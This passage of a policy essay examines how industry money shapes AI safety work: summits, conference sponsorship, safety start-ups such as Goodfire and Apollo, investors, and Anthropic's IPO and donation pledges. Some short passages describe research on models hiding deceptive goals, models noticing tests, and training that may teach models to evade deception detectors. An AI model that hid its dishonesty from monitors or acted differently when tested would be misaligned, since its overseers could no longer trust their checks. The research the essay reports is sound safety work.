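After the Paris summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued against steering the New Delhi summit back to Bletchley's goals. He expected that a summit that tried to cover extreme risk, economic growth and inclusion would produce weak results on all three. He preferred separate talks on security risks that included technical experts, partly because the US government might find a narrow subject less threatening.

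Events in New Delhi mostly support him. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people discussed loss of control and child safety in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that neither topic made it into the official outcome. Russell was more hopeful, because he thought it was a good sign that companies had made any commitments. He wanted those commitments to lead to binding international agreements.

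Side events at a summit have the same weakness as conversations in its corridors. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference during the Paris summit week. In *Paris AI Summit summary*, Knott found much of interest there and at other side events, but asked how any of it could get into the agreements that leaders sign. Companies and the White House made the safety promises that followed the Hugging Face hack, without a summit.

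### Google's sponsorship of a fairness conference

Academic conferences depend on companies more directly, because companies help fund them. FAccT is a yearly conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In 2021 its organisers suspended Google's sponsorship after the company dismissed Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its AI ethics team. Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. Her dispute with Google started over a paper on the dangers of large language models that Google did not want her to publish in that form. FAccT published the paper in 2021.

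Google sponsored each of the conference's first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored two, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project*. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) describes researchers going to company-sponsored cocktail parties after the sessions to discuss working together. It argues that the two sides needed each other because academics had the failures of large technology companies to write about, and the companies gained legitimacy by joining the discussion. Sponsors can gain this legitimacy and access to researchers without influencing any papers.

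By suspending the sponsorship, the organisers stopped lending their reputation to a company that had just removed two of the field's best-known researchers. The suspension did Google little harm, but it shows that a conference can turn away a large and regular sponsor. The organisers had published a statement on sponsorship before the dispute, but disclosure alone did not spare them from having to decide whether to keep Google as a sponsor.

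Companies also had influence through their researchers. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) reports that one person involved in the conference wanted it to be more careful about giving important positions to researchers from large technology companies. Another pointed out that some questions are difficult to ask inside a company, so company researchers may never bring them to a conference. Suspending a sponsor addresses neither problem, because the company's employees can still submit papers and help run the event.

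### Recruiters at effective altruism conferences

Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined, according to Transformer. Many people at Anthropic have belonged to the effective altruism community for years, so the other employees may have come to see friends or decide where to donate.

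But employees who aren't recruiters can also attract people to their company. People go to these conferences largely for one-to-one meetings, and many are deciding what to do with their careers. A student who meets several enthusiastic people from Anthropic and nobody from a small nonprofit may come away thinking that Anthropic is the obvious place to work on safety. The organisers get experienced guests and the company meets candidates who already care about AI risk, but the nonprofits that are meant to check companies like Anthropic may end up with fewer recruits.

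Conference attendees can also influence people in industry. At an earlier effective altruism conference in Berkeley, one attendee argued to a new graduate, who had just joined a team building machine-learning software, that the work was bad for the world and that the graduate should do something else, or at least get colleagues talking about safety. The graduate seemed receptive. The same attendee had less success with a team designing faster connections between AI chips. The team said it would supply only organisations doing safety research, but the attendee thought every organisation it named was mainly building more capable AI and had only a small alignment team.

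Inviting a company's employees is easier to defend than taking its money. One Effective Altruism Forum user liked the idea of AI safety conferences but thought it would be "a pretty bad idea" for industry to subsidise them. They preferred companies to fund things like interpretability research, where a conflict of interest would probably do less damage. This seems right, because a biased conference can change which projects hundreds of people hear about, while a biased research grant distorts one project. But organisers without sponsors must charge more for tickets, find a donor or help fewer people with travel.

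Another forum member went further and proposed a conference to introduce policymakers to AI risk without inviting staff from frontier companies, except those who also work on safety, security or ethics. The member argued that company lobbyists already meet policymakers easily and would use up time that others need more. But they felt uneasy about turning away a senior person at a leading company, and stopped endorsing the exact plan after experienced organisers criticised it. Excluding companies altogether would also leave policymakers unable to question them in front of their critics.

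### How money can shape a programme

A company can influence an event in several ways, some of which have better evidence behind them than others.

- Choosing speakers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* recounts that Google planned and sponsored a conference to change how policymakers thought about competition law, and invited a "token Google critic" to make it look balanced. This is a documented case, though it has nothing to do with AI safety.

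- Topics that nobody proposes. Participants in FAccT described this problem, but it is very hard to prove, because a talk that nobody offers leaves no trace.

- Recruitment. The San Francisco registrations show that companies come in numbers. Whether this makes organisers or speakers gentler towards them is only a suspicion.

- Paying for travel. Some medical researchers want to stop drug companies from funding doctors' trips to conferences. An AI company that paid for students' flights might earn similar goodwill, but that too is a guess from another field.

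- The wish to keep a sponsor. An organiser may quietly drop a critical session without any request from the company. FAccT's organisers did the opposite in 2021, but a conference that gives in has no reason to announce it.

*Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) explains why so much of the concern about sponsors' influence remains suspicion. Most research on sponsored conferences comes from medicine and public health, and consists mainly of qualitative work and case studies of particular sponsors. Few people have studied sponsorship in computer science, although NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had at least two large technology companies among its top sponsors every year from 2015 to the end of the decade.

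Organisers of safety events can act before better research is available. They can publish what each sponsor paid and received, keep sponsors out of decisions about the programme, mark recruiters' badges, and put travel money into a common fund so that no student owes a trip to a particular company. These rules would take little money or effort, but they would not help with topics that nobody proposes, so organisers would have to invite critical talks on those themselves.

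### Why speak to industry audiences anyway

People at industry events decide which AI systems their companies release, buy and connect to company data, and they seldom hear from safety researchers. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, said before the Paris summit that business people felt the conversation about AI escaping control had moved on, while recent experiments were making scientists more worried. Researchers will not close that gap by talking only to one another. In Paris, thousands of business people met at Station F while safety specialists presented to their colleagues in hotels.

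Business audiences also have some power over AI companies because they buy from them. A bank manager who has heard about the Hugging Face hack might ask a supplier harder questions before giving an AI agent access to customers' accounts.

The main objection to speaking at an industry event is that the speaker makes the event look responsible without changing what the audience does. One FAccT participant similarly feared that companies would adopt parts of the field's work in ways that barely help the people affected by their systems but create "a false sense of legitimacy". A 20-minute safety talk between two product launches could easily have that effect.

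Speakers can avoid most of the risk if they choose the subject, are free to name companies, and pay for the trip from independent funds. A speaker who accepts a large fee and hopes to be invited back has an incentive to please the organizers, much as an evaluator hoping for another contract has an incentive to please the client.

It is harder to know whether such talks achieve anything. Applause is poor evidence, and so is a friendly conversation like the one in Berkeley, unless the graduate later acted on it. A speaker could ask to meet the people who approve releases or purchases, then check a few months later whether they had changed anything.

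## Selling safety: start-ups, business customers and investors

A bank that worries about AI agents can question the supplier, but it can also pay another company to test or monitor the agents. Some AI safety researchers hope to build businesses on this demand, which would give them an income that doesn't depend on donors. Others expect customers and investors to pull the research away from the dangers that originally worried the researchers.

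### The case for a safety business

A safety nonprofit can suddenly lose its funding if one large donor fails. The FTX Future Fund had granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in six months when it collapsed in 2022. Investors have far more to spend than donors. Mawby and Landes, in *AI safety needs startups*, put venture capital investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025. They note that one start-up, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give away in a year.

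Mawby and Landes also think that needing customers keeps safety work useful, because a company that sells something useless soon runs out of money, while a researcher with a sympathetic grantmaker can spend years on the wrong problem. Products can also add protection in places where research papers seldom have an effect. Card networks and payment processors check transactions for fraud, as banks do, and Mawby and Landes want safety companies to add similar checks between an AI model and its users. Both have a stake in the argument, since Mawby is building a safety company and Landes works for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety and helps people start such companies.

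Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, writes in *The case for AGI safety products* that safety research is becoming expensive. He expects AI to do more of the testing and monitoring of other AI, and thinks an organisation could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing power for this in 2026 or 2027. He guesses that investors would provide that much money faster than donors would.

### What customers pay for

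Businesses want a chatbot that doesn't leak their clients' data or invent a refund policy, and they want to satisfy regulators. Few are looking for protection against a global catastrophe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei has argued that the two aims go together, because businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. That is partly true, but a business can be satisfied with a model long before it is safe enough to run a laboratory unsupervised.

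Eric Ho, who had left his recruitment-software company because he was worried about AI, saw the same difficulty in December 2023. In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, he guessed that a mid to high single-digit percentage of all AI spending would go on risk and compliance. But he expected a monitoring company's customers to want it mostly to look for mundane faults.

Hobbhahn warned in reply that a company might start by testing the most advanced models, then notice that only a few developers build them, while many other businesses would pay for tests of ordinary AI products. Each step towards the larger market would be easy to justify, because a bigger company could do more safety research later. By then, some investors would have joined only for the product, and some employees would want to work only on it.

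Kat Woods, who advises people on AI safety careers, recommends trying to start a nonprofit first. She thinks donors distort an organisation's choices only slightly, since most of them also want to improve the world, but customers distort them massively because they want their own problems solved. In her view, a company's ability to raise more money and move faster doesn't help if it is pursuing the wrong goals.

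Hobbhahn has since decided that a safety business can work. Apollo has become a public benefit corporation that charges for evaluations and is building products to monitor AI coding agents. He thinks the argument depends mainly on whether lessons from today's customers will still apply to much more capable AI. A tool that catches a coding agent deleting a customer's database might also catch a future agent sabotaging safety research, but one that stops a chatbot from swearing probably wouldn't. He considers monitoring the most promising case but accepts that nobody has yet verified this in practice, and he worries about motivated reasoning, including his own.

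The new products could complicate Apollo's other work. If OpenAI bought one, Apollo would be assessing a company that was also a customer for its products. Researchers objected to this sort of tie when Anthropic hired Accenture.

Businesses might also have paid for this kind of safety anyway. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* contrasted more than $67 billion of yearly investment in AI with $250 million for AI safety. A reader responded that much of the AI work at their ordinary job was already about reliability, and the reply conceded that commercial AI gives reliability and security a healthy priority. A safety-minded founder adds little by selling what others would have sold. Hobbhahn's best answer is that founders who only want profit will wait until customers notice a problem, and by then it may be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

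Companies already pay Vals AI to test how well models do professional work, such as legal and financial tasks. The results are useful to a law firm, but being good at reviewing contracts doesn't make a model less likely to help someone build a weapon.

One commenter on Mawby and Landes's post thought better products could even be harmful, because AI's mistakes keep companies and governments from using it more recklessly. The reply was that money and national security drive the race, whatever safety researchers do. Another commenter said safety companies almost inevitably make things worse. Mawby and Landes concede that many will drift into work on capabilities, but the reply to this commenter was that there were too few examples to establish a pattern. Three companies are also too few, though they have drifted to different degrees.

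### Conjecture and Safe Superintelligence

Connor Leahy and two colleagues founded Conjecture in London in 2022. They took venture capital and planned to pay for alignment research by selling products. The company published interpretability research in its first year, and in 2023 it released a transcription tool called Verbalize. Transcription has little to do with preventing a catastrophe, so the tool fits Hobbhahn's description of a product meant to subsidise research that then competes with it for staff.

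Conjecture's research also changed, and by 2023 the company was promoting Cognitive Emulation. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) describes this as a design that limits an AI's abilities and makes it reason in ways people can follow. Few customers were asking for less capable AI, so the change doesn't look like a concession to them. But too little is public about Conjecture's sales and its dealings with investors to say what caused it.

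Safe Superintelligence has avoided having any customers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 with what its website calls "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It raised $1 billion within four months. The chipmaker Nvidia later added $5 billion, bringing the reported total to $8 billion, almost 40 times what Coefficient Giving gave to all work on advanced AI in 2024 and 2025. Not all of this money is for safety, because the company also intends to make AI more capable. Singh cites a count by The Economist of 29 such research companies founded over two years. Fewer than 35% of them had released anything commercial.

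A company with nothing to sell can't be diverted from its research by customers, but it also gets none of the feedback that Mawby and Landes value. Safe Superintelligence has published so little that outsiders can't judge its research. Its commercial plans may have changed. Sutskever originally meant to release nothing before superintelligence, but in November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it can do. That is a reasonable safety argument, and gradual release would also give his investors an earlier return.

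Although the start-up had plenty of money, one of its founders, Daniel Gross, left for a highly paid job at Meta (Renbarger and Weber, 2026, *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*).

### Goodfire and the move into training

Ho acted on one of his own ideas in 2024, when he co-founded Goodfire, the interpretability company that now has researchers inside OpenAI. His co-founders were Tom McGrath, who had started DeepMind's interpretability team, and Dan Balsam. Goodfire has published a lot, so its case is easier to follow than the other two.

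| Funding round | Amount | What Goodfire emphasised at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7 million | Making models easier to understand and edit, and using its tools to audit them |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Ember, a platform for inspecting and adjusting a model's internal workings |
| February 2026 | $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion | Controlling what a model learns in training, and learning new science from models |

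Anthropic joined Goodfire's second funding round. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reports that Amodei called this kind of interpretability "among the best bets" for making AI understandable. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced the third round, named Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners. The company had halved a language model's hallucinations and had found a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers by studying how a biological model worked. The biomarkers could be very valuable to patients, but finding them isn't AI safety work.

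Goodfire's work on training is more controversial. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath explains the idea using the example of a model that learns mathematics from solutions written in pirate slang. Ordinary training teaches the model both the mathematics and the slang. Goodfire wants to identify which internal features each example would strengthen, then keep the change that improves the mathematics and discard the slang. Developers could use the same method to stop a model from learning to deceive people.

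Critics fear that this would ruin the tools for detecting deception. Suppose a developer has a detector that recognises dishonest thoughts in a model's internal activity, and trains the model until the detector stops flagging it. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to be dishonest in a way the detector misses. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* calls this an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tools people need to check it.

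Goodfire's work on hallucinations provides some evidence that a detector can still work after being used in training. The detector ran on a frozen copy of the model while the model itself was trained, and it could still recognise hallucinations in the trained model. Hallucinations are a fairly easy test, however, because a model that makes things up isn't trying to avoid detection. McGrath proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. He has also said he would endorse the technique for a risky case like a frontier model only if someone found a strong solution to the problem of training breaking the detector. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, a Google DeepMind researcher defends the work as a normal part of the field and argues that nobody yet knows how easily such detectors break.

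Investment probably let Goodfire expand an idea it already had, rather than changing the direction of its research. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* describes the work on training as a "new pillar" that Goodfire announced along with the $150 million. But Goodfire's website already mentioned the "intentional design" of AI systems in March 2025, before the second round, and its founders had wanted to make models editable from the beginning. In the discussion of the DeepMind researcher's post, one critic could not see where more than $1.2 billion of future profits would come from unless Goodfire helped to train frontier models. The researcher thought scientific discoveries might be lucrative enough, or that investors were betting on an exciting field without a great business plan.

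While OpenAI was investigating its security breaches in the summer of 2026, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times, and a senior OpenAI executive proposed buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays the report that Goodfire's managers declined because they expected to create more long-term value by staying independent and selling to several developers. Goodfire therefore kept its tools available to OpenAI's competitors, but its growth depends partly on selling to the companies whose models it examines.

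### What investors can do

Investors could also put pressure on frontier companies, and some safety groups have started to address them. In *Why AI Safety is a Capital Allocation Problem*, a talk for a safety group in Hong Kong, the venture capitalist and former OpenAI researcher Jenny Xiao set out to explain how investors' expectations influence which risks companies take seriously, often without anyone asking them to cut corners. Investors have four main ways to influence a company.

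- They can set terms before they pay. OpenAI's investors reportedly used this power to press for an end to the nonprofit's control. An investor could equally insist on outside audits, but would have to compete with others who don't.

- They can ask for information, such as how much a company spends on safety. Once a company sells shares to the public, American law also obliges it to disclose its main risks.

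- They can vote on directors and on shareholder resolutions, if their shares carry votes.

- They can sell. This only passes the shares to someone who minds less, unless so many people sell that the price falls and the company finds it harder to raise money or pay staff in shares.

Investors can also penalize a company for being careful. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that some investors could value Anthropic's shares less because it is a public benefit corporation. But the shares rose in November after Anthropic paused its next model, though one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer pause.

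### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, in October 2026. It devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX had devoted 38 pages to risks in its prospectus. Anthropic warned that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that a serious accident at any frontier company could hurt its business by provoking public anger and new regulation. An investor who owns shares in several AI companies therefore has a financial reason to want all of them to be careful.

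The disclosure was useful but incomplete. In a September draft, Anthropic admitted that its models may realise when they are being tested, which limits how well it can assess their safety. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the company called safety work "resource-intensive" but gave no figure for what it spends. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the final document mentions existential risk only briefly and makes the company sound as normal as possible. Companies also list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, so a frank warning doesn't prove that the company will act on it.

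Investors have little financial reason to act on the risk of human extinction. If an investor believes there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone, whichever company builds it, that chance lowers the expected return on Anthropic shares, supermarket shares and government bonds by the same proportion, so it gives the investor no reason to choose one over another. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Anthropic's shares and its bonds. Smaller disasters give investors more reason to act, because the company could survive and face lawsuits. Trevor Noren, an investment researcher quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), thought the more immediate question was whether misbehaving models would stop Anthropic from growing.

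Shareholders who do want to act have little power at Anthropic. The founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. A fund that bought a tenth of the ordinary voting shares would have about 5% of the votes, and all the ordinary shareholders together would have only 49.9%. Google and Amazon hold shares without votes.

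The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, although one of those seats has more complicated rules. Mowshowitz reports that the founders can overrule the trust with the support of employees, whose special votes depend largely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

This structure protects the founders both from investors who might object to a costly pause and from investors who want more caution. Shareholders therefore have to trust the judgement of founders who have fortunes in the company.

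Anthropic's suppliers may limit it more than its shareholders do. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. The total includes $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it needs to keep growing to pay the rest. A long pause could leave it paying for computers it wasn't using.

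Evidence from shareholder resolutions is thin. In February 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. About 37% of the votes supported the request, which is a lot for a resolution that management opposes but not enough to pass. The request was about workers and ethics more than catastrophe. Founders control most of the votes at Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic. Anthropic went public only in November 2026, so its new shareholders have had little time to propose anything.

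### Insurers and large customers

Insurers can put pressure on a company by refusing cover, charging more for risky systems or insisting on precautions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced forms for 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Businesses that still want protection may turn to specialists such as the AI Underwriting Company, which Hobbhahn lists among his examples of safety businesses. The company's standard, AIUC-1, sets requirements for AI agents in areas such as security, data protection and reliability, and the company links insurance to meeting them.

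Such a standard is probably most useful against ordinary accidents. Insurers cap payouts, so under a policy with a $50 million limit, a $50 billion accident costs the insurer no more than a $50 million one, and the insurer has no financial reason to demand extra precautions against the larger accident. There is also no good public evidence yet that an insurer has made a frontier company change or delay a model.

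Large customers have more obvious power. Two of them accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, roughly $1.1 billion, and neither had a long-term contract. They could have asked for an independent audit as a condition of staying. But big customers have their own interests. Those Anthropic now relies on include SpaceX, which owns a competing AI developer, and Microsoft, which also sells Anthropic computing power.

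In the best-documented case of a customer using its power over safeguards, the customer pushed for fewer of them. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. Anthropic kept its position. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

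## Anthropic shares and the funding of safety nonprofits

Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to give much of their stock to charity, and likely recipients include nonprofits that study or criticise AI companies. A safety nonprofit could soon get most of its income from people who work at a company it is supposed to scrutinise.

### Why safety researchers started an AI company

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. They said they started the company in 2021 to put safety first from the beginning. They argued that safety researchers needed to experiment on the most capable models, which almost nobody could do without building one. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Vox in 2023 that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by access to such models. In one planned experiment, researchers would give a version of Claude a secret goal, to use the word "paperclip"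 as often as possible, and see whether ordinary training removed the deception.

Vox pointed out that the argument also suited people who needed to raise a lot of money. In a pitch deck that leaked in 2023, Anthropic sought up to $5 billion for models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy".

Some of Anthropic's early money came from people who worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was among the first investors, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, also invested early. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, represented the first round of investors on Anthropic's board. He therefore helped decide which nonprofits got money while he was a director of a company that some of them studied.

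Some early supporters understood that Anthropic would stay close to the frontier without pushing it forward. In 2022 Dario Amodei said the company should build models near the state of the art but not race ahead, build bigger models than others or stir up excitement about them. People disagree about whether he was making a promise or describing the plan at the time. Anthropic now competes to release the most capable models, and its supporters had no way to enforce a spoken statement.

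### What the founders and staff have pledged

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. At that price, the planned gifts come to nearly $250 billion.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Who decides where it goes | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | The founders, who can also change their minds | Some after about 180 days, the rest within a year |
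| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company | $70 billion | Anthropic | No timetable yet |
| Staff pledges | About $20 billion | Mostly the staff | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company matching of staff pledges | About $46 billion | Depends on the matching programme | After the staff pledge shares |

The staff and matching figures are TechCrunch estimates based on a share price of about $95, converted to the offer price. Each $1 change in the share price moves the total by about $3 billion, and the price swung by more than $30 in the first three days of trading.

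The founders' pledges are the largest item and the least certain. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. The founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. A founder could also give away 98% of a stake and still help to control the special voting share, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). That founder would have less money at stake in Anthropic's success but would still be running the company.

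About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. If a longer-serving employee pledges 1,000 shares, charities would receive 4,000, worth $332,000 at the offer price. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. But many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

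The Public Benefit Fund may do little for safety nonprofits. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company will keep its safety research in-house because that research has commercial value as well as public benefit. The only use of the fund it describes in any detail is helping workers harmed by AI. Anthropic may add another 2% of its shares to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50%.

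Anthropic wholly owns the fund. Because the fund is not a charitable foundation, it does not have to pay out a minimum amount each year or file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that the trade-off is that decisions stay with the company and "transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has said it will report on what the fund does.

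### A field that already depends on one donor

Even a small part of this money would greatly increase funding for AI safety. If 1% of the total reached safety groups, they would get about $2.5 billion. By Transformer's count, Coefficient Giving's grants for all work on advanced AI in 2024 and 2025 combined came to more than $205 million, about a twelfth as much. The real share could be much lower than 1%, because many of Anthropic's staff care about global health or animal welfare. Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least 50 current and former employees who have signed a pledge to give away 10% of their income. That pledge began as a promise to fight poverty in poor countries.

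Safety groups now depend heavily on Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from their foundation through Coefficient, and that many organisations got around 80% of their budgets that way. When the foundation stopped funding several kinds of work, including that of many think tanks with Republican ties and organisations linked to LessWrong, those groups had few other funders to turn to.

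Few people choose the grants, either. Coefficient's technical safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025 and handled more than $140 million that year. Sophie Kim, who is helping to start an advisory group for donors, thinks the field needs people who can judge grants more than it needs money. If she is right, newly rich employees who want to give quickly will ask the same few advisers for help, giving those advisers a lot of influence over where the money goes.

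### How the money could change the recipients

An organisation that hopes for a large gift has the same reason to soften its reports as an evaluator that hopes for another contract. To guard against this kind of bias, Anthropic gives the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust no shares, since owning them could tempt the trustees to put the share price ahead of safety.

Nonprofits that might review Anthropic have no comparable protection. The company's responsible scaling policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, wrote on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for potential reviewers. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still get most of its income from people who own them.

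Donors may also change the field by choosing which work to fund. Kim expects Anthropic money to go overwhelmingly to technical research, and she urges other donors to pay for lobbying and advocacy instead. Employees may prefer technical research simply because they understand it best, but they also have a financial reason not to support campaigns for a pause, since a pause could lower the value of their remaining shares.

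New donations could reshape the field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose technical groups and campaigners for a pause each spend $10 million a year, and new donors then give $80 million a year to the technical groups alone. The campaigners' share of spending would fall from 50% to 10%. Most new jobs, conferences and papers would then come from the technical groups, even though the campaigners' arguments would be no weaker.

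Holly Elmore believes something like this has already happened. She runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", Transformer reports. The accusation is hard to test, because Coefficient may think that her campaign won't work, and American law limits what a private foundation can spend on lobbying.

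Moskovitz and Tuna also moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. They have not named the nonprofit, but the people who run it now have a reason to want Anthropic's shares to rise.

Even a nonprofit that resists all this could lose the public's trust. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that opponents could easily portray recipients as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) describes one such opponent, a former White House official who attacked Anthropic by circulating a post about charity that Amodei wrote in 2010. An evaluator that publishes its methods and data still can't prove that it would have written the same report without the money.

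### The case for taking it

Refusing Anthropic money would leave most safety groups dependent on Coefficient, which has nontrivial ties to Anthropic itself. In 2025, Coefficient called for more funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Individual Anthropic employees can also pay for lobbying and political campaigns that a foundation can't support.

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, who between them hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares and are unlikely to agree about everything. By March 2026 they had given about $400,000 to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores, a New York legislator who supports AI safety regulation. The company has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. These gifts are evidence against the prediction that Anthropic money will pay only for technical research. But Anthropic itself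 supports some regulation, and a donor has less to lose by backing rules the company can accept than by backing a campaign that would stop its work.

The donors may also be less independent of one another than their number suggests. They work for the same company, hear many of the same arguments and own the same stock. If they leave their decisions to Coefficient, which now accepts outside money and advises donors who plan to give more than $250,000 a year, it will remain the field's main judge of what is worth funding.

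Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, is more hopeful about the employees than many of the movement's members are. He trusts most of them to keep their promises, and would be "very enthusiastic" if they spent the money on improving their own industry, since they know it well. But he told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and that companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is accountable to someone.

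So far, the prospect of donations has not silenced Anthropic's critics. In February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause, many people in the safety community objected loudly, even though a share offering already seemed likely. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between the company and the movement that helped create it. The continued criticism is encouraging, but the people who complain in public may not be those hoping for a grant, and most of the money has yet to arrive.

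The case for accepting the money is strongest for groups that don't evaluate Anthropic. A team that studies how to detect new pandemics could use it with little risk to its findings. The risk is much greater for an organisation that tells the public whether Claude is safe, and no amount of extra research would fully make up for a verdict that people can't trust.

### What the recipients' rules allow

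Some of the organisations best placed to receive this money have already decided to refuse it.

| Organisation | Its work | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Testing models and reviewing companies' safety claims | No money from AI companies and, under the current rule on its own *Why donate?* page, no gifts that frontier company employees make or direct |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Journalism about AI, including Transformer | No money from frontier developers, and at present no personal donations from their employees |
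| Epoch AI | Tracking AI progress | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI | Research on AI safety | No published policy on donations from frontier company employees, as of March 2026 |

Organisations whose main product is judgements about AI companies have the strictest rules. METR and Tarbell can afford theirs only because other donors exist. Epoch also publishes judgements about companies' models, so its looser rule is harder to defend. Since the FrontierMath affair, however, it has promised to disclose industry funding.

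The three groups in the last row may still have private rules about which donations they accept. MIRI may not have to choose very often, since Transformer expects it and PauseAI to receive little. Even so, a nonprofit should publish its rule before an offer arrives, because a director will find it much easier to refuse a hypothetical $5 million than an actual offer that would pay for 20 colleagues.

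Money can also reach an organisation with strict donation rules indirectly. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants, has given money to Tarbell. If Anthropic employees gave to Longview and Longview's staff then independently chose to support Tarbell, Tarbell's ban on personal donations might not apply. The rule on METR's *Why donate?* page covers an employee who tells a fund where to send a gift, but probably not one who lets the fund decide. That rule is stricter than the one METR described to Transformer in March 2026. An organisation can close this gap by asking every large funder how much of its money comes from people at AI companies.

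### Ways to accept money with less influence

A reply to *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the expected donations, suggests safeguards including disclosure, limits on funding from any one source and longer funding commitments. Pooled funds, blind grants and binding pledges could also help.

- Pooled funds. Many donors pay into one fund, and its staff choose the recipients. This protects a critic of Anthropic only if the staff can support that critic without losing next year's donations. Donors should therefore pay in several years' money at once and have no say over individual grants.

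- Blind grants. The recipient doesn't learn who paid, so it can't flatter that person. This would achieve less here than in most fields. A safety group that receives an anonymous $10 million in summer 2027 will probably guess where the money came from, and it could still go easy on the company.

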